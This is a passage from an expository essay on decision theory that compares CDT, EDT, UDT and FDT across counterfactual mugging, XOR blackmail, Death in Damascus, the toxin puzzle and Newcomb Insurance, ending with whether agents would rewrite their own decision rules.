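For an agent that takes into account how the coin fell, paying costs $10 and brings nothing. CDT and EDT agents therefore refuse, but a UDT agent pays.

Paying Omega is harder to accept than paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is alive because it is the kind of agent that pays, but an agent that pays Omega after the coin lands heads gets nothing for its money, then or later. It would have received the $100 only if the coin had landed tails. On heads, the agent that refuses ends up richer. The payer's advantage appears only across many flips. Over a thousand independent muggings, it can expect to gain about $45,000.

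Paying can be better even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the game as a short program with a prediction subroutine, and the agent pays if doing so makes a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. Suppose Omega is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike. With the figures above, a payer expects $100q on tails and a refuser expects $100(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.55. Dai's stakes are $100 against $10,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.505.

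The main argument for paying is that the agent would have agreed to it before the flip. A CDT agent would have agreed too, but only if its agreement could still influence the prediction. If Omega works from a scan of the agent's brain taken yesterday, a CDT agent that hears the offer while the coin is in the air will not agree, because agreeing can't change the scan. An EDT agent will probably agree, since its willingness is evidence of what the scan shows. A UDT agent will pay even if it never had the chance to agree beforehand.

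Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian policy towards one's own possible selves, in which the self who sees heads gives up $10 because the self who sees tails gains $100. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* ties this to the view that every outcome of a chance event really happens, in parallel universes, and that a person doesn't differ in principle from an automaton that works the same way. On that view, Omega's prediction on tails is another occasion on which the agent itself makes the choice, and the mugging is an ordinary trade between branches.

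Someone who thinks that the coin landed heads and that no other branch exists won't find this argument persuasive, because utilitarians give up money only for people who exist. Such a person can still accept the argument from prior agreement, but must then explain why an agreement nobody made should bind anyone. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should rank policies by its prior even after it has learned more, as the UDT formula requires whether or not parallel universes exist.

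Updateful and updateless theories also differ in which problems count as fair tests. According to Arbital, a problem is fair to an updateless theory if the payoff depends only on how the agent would behave given any possible input, including inputs it never receives. For an updateful theory, the payoff may depend only on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually receives. Omega is unfair by the updateful standard because, on tails, it withholds $100 based on how the agent would have responded to a request Omega never made.

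The right prior for the agent is also less obvious than it looks. The story begins with the coin already on heads, but the calculation begins with even odds, so someone has to turn the story into a prior before applying UDT. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* treats this step as important work in its own right. Newcomb's problem can be taken at face value because the agent has seen nothing that bears on the prediction. But if Omega turns up unannounced with the coin already flipped, the agent never knew about the offer without also knowing the result. The prior is then a hypothetical state of knowledge that includes the rules of the game but not the result of the flip. A prior that also left out the rules would have to cover every other strange being the agent might have met, including any that reward people for refusing Omega, and with enough weight on those the agent should refuse.

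### Two buttons and a missing memory

UDT 1.0 has a flaw that Dai noticed within a year. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it this is its second time, and asks it to press again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

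The agent should press green twice. But on the second occasion, a UDT 1.0 agent chooses only F(second time) and has to estimate F(first time). If it assigns probability r to having pressed red the first time, and doesn't take its present choice as evidence about the earlier one, then green is worth $10(1 − r) and red is worth $5r, so red is better whenever r is above two thirds. An agent with a prior belief that it tends to press red will therefore press red both times, confirming that belief each time.

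Oddly, the agent does better with less information. If nobody tells it which press this is, it observes the same thing both times, so a single output determines both presses. The agent then compares $10 with $5 and presses green.

A different prior would help this agent, such as one on which its two presses almost always match. Dai's own example is harder to repair that way. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Suppose copy 1 believes that if it chooses A, copy 2 will too. By symmetry, the same holds for B, so copy 1 expects nothing either way. Suppose instead it believes that the copies will choose differently. Then A and B look equally good, so it may as well choose A, and copy 2 chooses A by the same reasoning. The copies could succeed if they happened to start out expecting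 copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B, but the theory doesn't give them that expectation.

This matters for logical decision theories generally. Their appeal comes largely from cases like the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent does well by recognizing that another reasoner will do as it does. The numbered copies know everything about their similarity, but they can't work out from it how to act differently from one another.

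Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy together:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | F = π) × U(o)

where π is a complete list of what the agent would do on each possible observation. The agent finds the best π, then looks up what π prescribes for the observation it has actually made. With the buttons there are four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent picks green both times. The copies also have four policies, two of which earn the money. Because both copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way. If they settle on "A for copy 1, B for copy 2", each reads off its own part.

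The same method takes care of the gym, since the policy already covers what to do when the agent remembers earlier trips.

Choosing a whole policy in advance takes an enormous amount of calculation. An agent that observes ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible observations. With two acts available for each, it has 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Demski and colleagues conclude that nobody could build a powerful agent that settles everything in one computation, and that a realistic agent must do some new reasoning when a situation arises. They therefore find UDT 1.0 more promising, despite its flaw. They also prove, under various assumptions, that neither version gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself.

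### Learning without updating

An agent that never updates can still act on what it learns, because its policy can depend on what it observes. Suppose its prior puts the chance of rain at 25%, and it looks outside and sees rain. It still gives dry days three times the weight of rainy ones, but it takes an umbrella because a policy of doing so when it sees rain has no effect on dry days.

Dai's post has a more exact example. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Consider its answer after one red ball. That answer affects its score only in the runs that start with red, and in four ninths of those the next ball is red too. If it answers p, its average score on that draw is

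4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on the first draw would give the same answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. The UDT agent reaches it by looking for the best policy, without ever setting the probability of the other runs to zero.

Demski and colleagues describe in general when an updateless agent chooses as an updated one would. The agent's expected utility is a sum over its possible observations, where each term is the probability of an observation times the expected utility given that observation. Suppose the agent's choice on seeing x changes neither the probabilities of the observations nor the expected utility given any other observation. Then the choice affects only the term for x, and the best choice for that term is the one an updated agent would make.

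Counterfactual mugging breaks this condition because the agent's response to heads changes what it receives on tails. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's response to a full box changes how likely it is to see one.

Information therefore does not harm an updateless agent in these problems, although it can harm an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. It takes one box and expects $990,000 if it can't see into box B, but takes both and expects about $11,000 if it can. An updateless agent has no use for a blindfold, because it can follow any policy it could follow blindfolded by doing the same thing whatever it sees. This assumes that the predictor responds to what the agent would do, not to whether it looked.

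A version of the mugging shows how finely UDT can distinguish between kinds of evidence. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Omega flips it n times as a demonstration, then makes the flip that counts. If k of the demonstration flips land heads, the chance of heads on the flip that counts is h = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose that on tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after that same demonstration. Paying then costs $10 with probability h and earns $100 with probability 1 − h, so the agent should pay if

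100(1 − h) > 10h

which means that h is below 10/11. If the demonstration was nine heads in nine flips, h is exactly 10/11 and the agent has no preference. After ten in ten, h is 11/12 and it should refuse. The UDT agent uses the demonstration here just as an updateful statistician would, while still refusing to update on the final flip.

Now suppose that on tails, Omega averages over every demonstration the agent might have seen and hands over the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of being willing to pay. If a demonstration had probability d beforehand, deciding to pay after seeing it raises that overall chance by d. Since the final flip had an even chance of tails before any demonstration, the expected reward rises by ½ × $100 × d, or $50d, while the expected cost is $10hd. Since h is at most 1, the gain from paying always exceeds the cost, even after a hundred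 heads in a row.

Demski and colleagues describe this agent as treating the coin as fair and the demonstration as irrelevant. With this way of averaging, that is slightly too strong, because the demonstration still affects the expected cost of paying and would change the agent's decision if Omega asked for more than $50. But they are right that the agent takes account of the demonstration to the extent that Omega does when reasoning about the agent. They would like an agent to treat what it learns by calculation in the same way, which is much harder to arrange.

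### Updateless is not the same as functional

Two separate ideas are easy to confuse because UDT and FDT agents agree so often. The first is to judge policies without updating on observations. The second is to treat one's choice as fixing the output of a computation wherever that computation occurs. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish these as two insights behind Dai's theory, and credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with reaching the second independently of Yudkowsky.

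MacDermott and colleagues distinguish them using what they call mechanised causal graphs. In an ordinary causal graph, each variable represents an event, such as the agent's act or the prediction. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each of these, representing how it comes about. For the act, the second variable is the agent's decision rule, which determines what the agent does on each observation. An accurate predictor's method of prediction depends on that rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the predictor as well as to the act.

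An updateful agent varies its act and takes its observations as given. An updateless agent varies its rule and does not condition on its observations. In either case, the agent can do the varying in an evidential way (conditioning on the act or rule as news), a causal way (setting it and tracing physical effects) or a functional way (setting it and tracing logical effects too). This makes six theories, which behave as follows:

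| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, box B full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT is the most revealing of the six. Its agent takes one box without any appeal to logic, because it imagines having had a different decision rule all along, which would have physically caused the predictor to make a different prediction. But it defects against its twin, because changing the physical result of compiling their shared source code on one machine doesn't affect the other machine. To cooperate, the agent has to imagine the code itself producing a different result on every machine, as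 an FDT agent does, or treat its own rule as evidence about its twin's, as an EDT agent does.

Refusing to update makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because neither player observes anything before choosing. EDT therefore agrees with updateless EDT there, and CDT agrees with updateless CDT.

Dai's theory is hard to place in this table. The formulas for UDT 1.0 and 1.1 above use conditional probability, which makes them look like forms of updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group Dai's theory with FDT, because Dai's agent seems to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where an updateless EDT agent might not. They add that neither UDT nor FDT has a formal definition that would settle the comparison.

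*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* offers a reason for the agent to smoke. Dai pictures the agent as having control over its own source code, but a lesion that inclines people to smoke must already have shaped part of that code. The UDT agent disregards the existing code when deciding what to write, so it no longer considers the link between lesion and choice. One reader replied that this seemed like cheating. The objection has some merit, since leaving the lesion's influence out of the model doesn't remove it from the agent's code.

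Updateless EDT has a clear advantage over FDT because it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, so the agent never has to work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, as the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also tries to avoid logical counterfactuals. Its agent treats each possible universe, including itself, as a program. It is unsure which universe it is in, and therefore which policy it is running. When it conditions on an act, it reasons as if the act decided which universe it is in. This captures some of what motivates FDT, but the agent evaluates single acts, as an EDT agent does, so it is closer to the functional idea than to the updateless one.

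### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail is a case in which an EDT agent does badly and merely refusing to update is enough to save it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an early version, which they call Evidential Blackmail. An AI system that trades shares has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there will be a scandal. The researcher then sends it a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

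- there will be a scandal
- the system would pay on receiving the message

("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) The message describes the whole procedure but doesn't reveal which of the two is true.

The system receives the message. If it follows EDT, it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is the better news, so it pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

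An updateless EDT agent compares the two policies before any message arrives:

Pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million lost

Refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million lost

The updateless agent refuses to pay, which leaves it better off by $99.6 million on average than an agent that would pay. The researcher writes 996 times in 1,000 to an agent that would pay, and it pays each time. The researcher writes only 4 times in 1,000 to an agent that would refuse, always when a scandal is coming anyway.

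This agent still reasons evidentially. It refuses to pay because, under its prior, the chance of a scandal is 0.4% whether or not it would pay, so a policy of paying is not evidence about scandals. Paying and scandals are correlated only among agents that receive the message, because the researcher chose the recipients in a way that creates the correlation. An EDT agent that updates on the message treats this correlation as a reason to pay.

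MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to refuse here, unlike EDT. Whether it does depends on the order of the agent's steps. If it first uses the message to form a view about the scandal and then imagines its function giving different outputs, the scandal stays fixed across those outputs, so paying only loses money and the agent refuses. If it imagines a different output first and then conditions on the message, it gets the same figures as EDT and pays. An updateless agent never conditions on the message, so its choice doesn't depend on this order.

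The smoking lesion is different because its correlation doesn't come from an observation. If the lesion shapes people's decision rules, then having a rule that leads to smoking is evidence of having the lesion even under the prior, so an updateless EDT agent will still refrain. It would smoke only if, like CDT and FDT agents, it didn't treat its own rule as a symptom.

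## Reconsideration: whether a choice survives being thought through again

An EDT agent refrains from smoking because its choice would be evidence about the lesion. Other agents can also learn something by noticing which way they are leaning. For example, an agent about to take both boxes from an accurate predictor has good reason to think that box B is empty. It can then think the choice through again with this evidence, and may change its mind. It may also reconsider much later, when it is time to carry out a plan.

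### Death in Damascus

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that is sure it will make that choice. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable for a CDT agent, because an agent that is sure it will take both expects box B to be empty and prefers $1,000 to nothing. Taking only box B is not ratifiable, because an agent that is sure it will do so expects the box to be full and would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000.

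In some problems, a CDT agent has no ratifiable option. In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper based the best-known example on a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death already had an appointment to meet him.

In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, Death wrote the appointment earlier, using a perfect prediction of where the agent would be. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. Let p be the agent's probability that it will stay in Damascus. Because the prediction is perfect, p is also its probability that Death will be there. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed when it compares its options:

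Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000,000

Flee: p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If the agent is 90% sure it will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so it decides to flee. But once it expects to flee, it also expects to find Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better and it has a reason to reverse its decision again.

The philosopher James Joyce proposed a way out in 2012, which Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, work through step by step. The agent treats its own calculation as evidence. It becomes somewhat more confident that it will do whatever currently looks better, recalculates, and repeats. It must not jump straight to certainty, or it would swing back and forth forever. It comes to rest where the two options are equally good:

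(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

p = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005

At that point the agent is 50.05% confident that it will stay, and each option seems worth $499,500. The slightly higher chance of meeting Death in Damascus exactly offsets the cost of fleeing.

This settles what the agent should believe about its choice, but causal theorists disagree about what it should then do. Joyce permits either act. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks CDT doesn't determine what the agent should do. Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent flips a mental coin weighted to match its beliefs. Death can predict that coin too, so the agent always dies, and 49.95% of the time it also wastes $1,000.

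The outcome of deliberation can depend on the problem. The philosopher Simon Huttegger has argued that an EDT agent that keeps learning about its own leanings will eventually agree with a CDT agent. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), such deliberation always reaches the same conclusion in Newcomb's problem, but in Death in Damascus it does so only under more questionable assumptions.

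Repeated calculation does help a CDT agent in other cases, such as one by Andy Egan in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like a world without them, but it is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and it very much wants to live. As it leans towards pressing, it becomes more confident that it is a psychopath, so it ends up almost certain not to press. Soares and Levinstein think this is close to the right answer. If being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act, an FDT agent refrains outright, because its choice would then determine whether it is a psychopath. If psychopathy is instead a brain condition that influences the choice, the FDT calculation is different.

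In Death in Damascus, an FDT agent does not oscillate between staying and fleeing. When it imagines fleeing, it imagines its decision function outputting "flee" and Death's book listing Aleppo. Death would meet it in either city, so staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth minus $1,000. Neither value depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to stay, so becoming sure that it will stay gives it no reason to reconsider. An EDT agent calculates the same values and also stays.

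### The coin that a CDT agent won't buy

The philosopher Arif Ahmed added another option in 2014. Someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether the agent will buy the coin but not how it will land, so an agent that picks its city by flipping the coin has a 50% chance of surviving.

A CDT agent declines. With the figures above, it values the coin at the average of staying and fleeing, minus the price:

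½ × (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + ½ × (p × $1,000,000 − $1,000) − $1 = $499,499

The p cancels out. Whatever the agent believes about Death's location, the better of its two original options seems worth at least $499,500, so the coin never seems worth a dollar. Yet the agent knows it will certainly die if it doesn't buy the coin. An FDT agent compares $499,499 with nothing and buys the coin.

Gibbard and Harper attribute the instability in the original problem to the man's situation. Wherever he goes, he will find that he would have lived had he gone to the other city. This explains why a CDT agent wavers, but not why the agent should turn down the coin.

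A better causal reply is that buying the coin isn't ratifiable either. Suppose the agent is sure it will buy the coin and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying in Damascus is then worth $500,000, which is $501 more than the coin. If Death is more likely to be in one city, going to the other is better still. So a causal theorist can say that someone who buys the coin makes the same mistake as someone who takes one box. Death's location is already settled, and the coin cannot take the agent anywhere it couldn't go without it. This reply is consistent but harder to accept here, because the agent is giving up what it believes is its only chance of survival to save a dollar.

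Another reply depends on what Death can foresee. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, distinguishes predictors who can foresee only that an agent will be undecided from those who can also foresee how the indecision will end. Against the weaker kind, an undecided agent already has about an even chance of escaping, so it need not pay for a coin. But Death in Ahmed's case is the stronger kind, able to foresee everything except the coin.

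Soares and Levinstein allow that some other form of CDT might recommend the coin, so they offer a case in which every standard form does badly. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. An agent who dies on Olympus first gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, for a net gain of $500, while one who survives there loses $1. Wherever Death is, either city is better than Olympus, so no CDT agent climbs, and all of them die with nothing. An FDT agent climbs, dies, and comes out $500 ahead.

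This case is more general than the coin but probably less persuasive. Anyone who takes both boxes already accepts that people who choose a dominated option (one that is worse in every possible state of the world) may end up richer. The coin troubles a causal theorist more because declining it seems wrong even to many people who would take both boxes.

### The toxin puzzle

An agent may also reconsider after it has settled on a plan. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. They will receive a million dollars in the morning if a reliable brain scanner finds that, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. They do not have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

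By the afternoon, the money either is or isn't in the bank, and drinking would only make the person ill. They can see this in advance, so at midnight they expect not to drink, and someone who expects to change their mind does not really intend to drink. The contract rules out hypnosis, forgetting, and outside incentives such as a bet with a friend. The driver in the hitchhiker's case wants to know what the passenger will do, whereas the billionaire cares only about the intention, which makes drinking seem even more pointless.

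Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control, because they are dispositions based on reasons to act. The person has a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. "One cannot intend whatever one wants to intend", just as one cannot believe whatever one wants.

Kavka allows that a promise to oneself could help someone who took pride in never breaking one. *resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009) develops this idea using the psychologist George Ainslie's "private side bets", in which a person stakes something of their own on following through. If failing to drink would make them lose confidence in all later resolutions, they may have a reason to drink. But this helps only if that confidence is worth more than a day of health.

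### Gauthier and McClennen: sticking to the plan

David Gauthier argued that a person can have reason to carry out an intention because forming it was worthwhile. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, distinguishes two versions of this view. In 1984, Gauthier held that an act is rational if intending it had the best expected results. By 1994, he also required that the person still expect to end up better off by acting on the intention than if they had never formed it.

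Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Under both versions, someone who has been paid should drink, since they still end up $990,000 ahead. If the scanner makes a mistake and the account is empty in the morning, the person should still drink under the 1984 version, because intending to drink was a good bet. They should not drink under the 1994 version, because drinking would now leave them worse off than if they had never intended it.

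MacIntosh objects that both theories sometimes require people to act directly against their own preferences, and proposes that they change those preferences first. If wanting to drink the toxin is the best way to get the million, it is rational to come to want it, and drinking then satisfies a real desire. Someone who could do this would have a reason to drink, but Kavka's puzzle is about a person who still has no wish to be ill.

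Edward McClennen's answer, from 1990, is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and sticking to it when following such plans is a good general policy, even if another act would now be better. McClennen sees the toxin puzzle as a coordination problem between the person at midnight and the same person the next afternoon. If the later self carries out the plan, the person gets the million. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticizes both Gauthier's and McClennen's treatments of how rationally intending an act relates to rationally doing it.

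### Bratman and Holton: when to reopen a plan

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman agrees with McClennen that a plan should carry some weight of its own. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. If they thought it over, they might prefer a concert. But thinking takes time, and changing the plan could upset other arrangements. It can therefore be reasonable to go in without reconsidering, even if reconsidering would have changed their mind.

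People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges those habits by their long-term results. For example, a friend who rarely reconsiders plans is easier to meet for lunch, and someone who trusts themselves to finish writing a book has more reason to start.

McClennen thinks this reasoning supports drinking the toxin, since a habit of sticking to such plans would win the million. Bratman disagrees because of J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. If someone follows a rule only for its consequences, and can plainly see that breaking it this time would be better, then following it anyway looks like rule worship. Bratman therefore thinks a person should set the habit aside and reopen a plan when doing so would obviously be worth the trouble, as it would be on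 the afternoon of the toxin, and they have no special reason to distrust their judgment.

Bratman suggests that the limit may not apply to someone designing an artificial planner. The designer can install whichever policy works best overall, and doesn't have to justify each act from the planner's point of view.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a further test by Bratman. A person should stick to a resolution only if they would later be glad to have kept it and would regret having broken it. The test separates the toxin case from ordinary temptation, because someone who keeps a resolution to stop after one drink is usually glad the next morning, while someone who already has the million has no reason to regret skipping the toxin.

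Temptation often changes people's judgment about what is best. On Richard Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation change the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first.

According to other notes from the same MIT OpenCourseWare course, it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, conclude that one should revise it, and then not revise it. But it need not be irrational to leave the question closed, even if reopening it would lead to a revision. Someone who never reopens the question might therefore drink the toxin without being irrational. The notes add that if people can't form the intention to drink, this doesn't show that forming it would be irrational. Another question in the notes is how we would raise children in a world full of toxin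 puzzles, and the answer is probably that we would raise them to drink the toxin.

Hinchman (2017) criticizes both Bratman and Holton, and tries to explain how an intention can make following through rational even if fresh deliberation would overturn it. On this view, a person who forms an intention expects their later self to be "swept along" by a story they are both part of. This may describe how people finish books and marathons, but it is less clear that it could lead someone in the toxin puzzle to drink the toxin and be ill for a day after they have seen that the money is already in their account.

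### What FDT and UDT recommend

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss the toxin, but their formula gives an answer. At midnight, the agent's intention depends on what it expects to decide in the afternoon. If it knows itself well, that expectation depends on the output of its decision function for the afternoon. The scanner reads the intention, so the payment depends on that output too. An FDT agent compares:

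Drink: $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $990,000

Refuse: $0

It drinks. A UDT agent gets the same figures by comparing policies before the offer's outcome is known, and also drinks.

The result depends on how closely the intention is tied to the later decision, so an agent that is better at deceiving itself has less reason to drink. Kavka mentions the possibility that past winners drank less often than past losers. If people can sincerely intend to drink regardless of what they will later decide, the afternoon's decision makes no difference to the payment, and an FDT agent should intend to drink and then refuse.

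If the scanner sometimes makes mistakes, a UDT agent's policy must also cover finding the account empty. Suppose the scanner detects 99% of intentions to drink. Being willing to drink even when unpaid then costs the agent $100 on average. If the scanner would register "I'll drink if you pay me" as a weaker intention, lowering the chance of payment by more than about 0.01 percentage points, the agent should drink even when it hasn't been paid. Here a UDT agent follows Gauthier's 1984 theory rather than his 1994 theory, for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging.

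In Kavka's view, an agent could have reason to be the kind of agent that drinks without having any reason to drink. A CDT agent would agree. It would take a pill tonight that made it drink tomorrow, if the contract allowed this, but it sees no point in drinking once it has the money. FDT is meant to supply a reason to drink. Soares and Levinstein stress that it is a theory of which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. In the afternoon, the agent asks what its decision function should output, and "drink" is the better answer. A UDT agent that chooses whole policies has a less direct reason to drink, which is that the best policy requires it.

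Bratman's objection is that a resolute chooser seems to worship a rule, because it sees that refusing would now be better and drinks anyway. An FDT or UDT agent can reconsider as often as it likes without having to resist its own judgment, because drinking is still better by its way of comparing options. The disagreement is then about how to compare options. Since the agent can see a million dollars in its account, a critic will say that its reason for drinking is only a reason to have been the kind of agent that drinks, described differently. Whether the critic is right depends on whether the agent should still count a possibility in which it was never paid.

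### Going to the gym every week

Repeated choices seem to be a more familiar case. In the gym example, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 and skipping a visit is worth $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make its later selves go.

The claim about CDT depends on details that the example leaves out. Suppose the agent needs thirty-six visits in thirty-six weeks, remembers how many it has made, and expects to keep the same preferences and to reason well later. In the last week, after thirty-five visits, a CDT agent will go because one more visit earns $1,000,000. The week before, it can foresee this, so it will go then too. By the same reasoning, it will go in the first week, as an FDT agent does, because starting leads to $1,000,000 and skipping every visit leads to only $36,000.

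Without a deadline, the CDT agent may never start. If it expects to start next week anyway, waiting a week gains it $1,000, and next week it can reason the same way. An FDT agent notices that a decision to wait would probably be repeated, and that waiting every week means never getting fit.

In this situation, the premise that the decisions have the same inputs is fairly plausible. The date and the agent's memories change, but before the first visit those changes have little bearing on whether to start. After twenty visits, the agent has made progress that does bear on the choice, so it is less clear that its decision will match its first one. A fever is also a relevant difference, and an agent that has one should be able to stay home without concluding that it always will. But if it counts every rainy day as a relevant difference, it can treat every week as an exception.

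Habit may also link this week's visit to later ones, or going may only be evidence that the agent is persistent. One way to tell these apart is to imagine a friend dragging the agent to the gym after it has decided to skip. If habit is responsible, even a forced visit should make later ones more likely. If going is only evidence of persistence, or if the link comes from shared reasoning, a forced visit should not affect later ones.

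A CDT agent can take the habit into account. If one visit raises its chance of getting fit by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the visit is worth more than the $1,000 it costs. An effect that small is plausible, so the fact that sensible people go to the gym is weak evidence for FDT. An EDT agent also counts going as good news about its character, but an FDT agent does so only if its character and its decision depend on the same reasoning.

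People sometimes reason in the opposite direction, from a prediction that they will fail. In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson discuss Pierre, who expects to reveal a friend's secret eventually and so decides to reveal it now, when he can gain from it. They think Pierre's decision is wrong, but they think someone who expects to be unkind to their mother on the phone may reasonably send her a card instead of calling. They allow this kind of hedging when the aim is to avoid an ordinary bad outcome, and wasted gym sessions seem to be one. Skipping the gym today is sensible if the agent's later failure really is a separate fact about it, but an FDT agent can't treat the failure as separate if the reasoning it is doing now will also produce it.

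### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's sequential puzzles test whether a CDT agent's separate choices add up to a sensible plan. In Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz sets out in detail, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take one box. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75. A bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

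| Choice and bet | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, a CDT agent trusts the predictor and bets on "accurate". But whatever the prediction was, taking one box and betting on "accurate" pays $50 less than taking both boxes and betting on "inaccurate". Taking both boxes and betting on "accurate" also pays $50 less than taking one box and betting on "inaccurate". Either way, the agent follows a plan that it knows is worse than another. Ahmed argues that this undermines the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which relies on the principle that one should never choose an act that one knows to be worse than another.

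Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like another person's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could make that happen alone. Similarly, an agent choosing boxes cannot also make itself bet on "inaccurate" later.

Seen this way, both first-stage choices are ratifiable. An agent sure that it will take one box and then bet on "accurate" expects $125, but only $25 if it switches. An agent sure that it will take both boxes expects $25, but expects to lose $75 if it switches. Schwarz prefers a form of CDT that selects the best stable option, which here is taking one box, with an expected gain of $125. An FDT agent also takes one box, because when it imagines taking both, it imagines the prediction changing too, and the $175 becomes a loss of $25.

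So the puzzle doesn't show that a CDT agent must end up poorer, and Schwarz's reply protects the argument for taking both boxes in a single choice. But Schwarz acknowledges a drawback. If the agent could settle both choices at once, no definite plan would be ratifiable, and it would waver as it did in Damascus. If it could also choose the boxes by a fair coin toss that the predictor couldn't foresee, it could rationally plan to do that and bet on "inaccurate". Facing the choices one at a time, with the same beliefs about the world and the same desires, it would take one box and bet on "accurate".

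## Self-modification: whether an agent would rewrite its later reasoning

In Newcomb Insurance, an agent choosing boxes could not also make itself bet on "inaccurate" later. A program that can edit its own code could write that bet into it. It could also write in a decision to pay the hitchhiker's driver, or replace its whole decision rule. A further test of a decision theory is therefore whether an agent that follows it, and could replace it, would keep it.

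### What a CDT agent would change

Suppose a CDT agent learns that a predictor will scan its code tomorrow and then set up Newcomb's problem. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If it edits itself tonight to take one box, the scan will pick up the edit, and it can expect $990,000. The agent makes the edit because doing so causes the predictor to predict that it will take one box.

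If the predictor scanned a CDT agent's code yesterday, no edit can change the scan. Editing itself to take one box would lose the agent $1,000 and gain it nothing, so it doesn't make the edit. By CDT's standards, an agent should stop using CDT for predictions that haven't been made yet but keep using it for those that have.

Soares and Fallenstein show the same reversal in a twin prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent can edit itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both copies can edit themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1, the agent edits itself to cooperate because both copies will inherit the edit. If it hasn't done so by time 3, it won't, because it then regards the other copy's choice as independent of its own.

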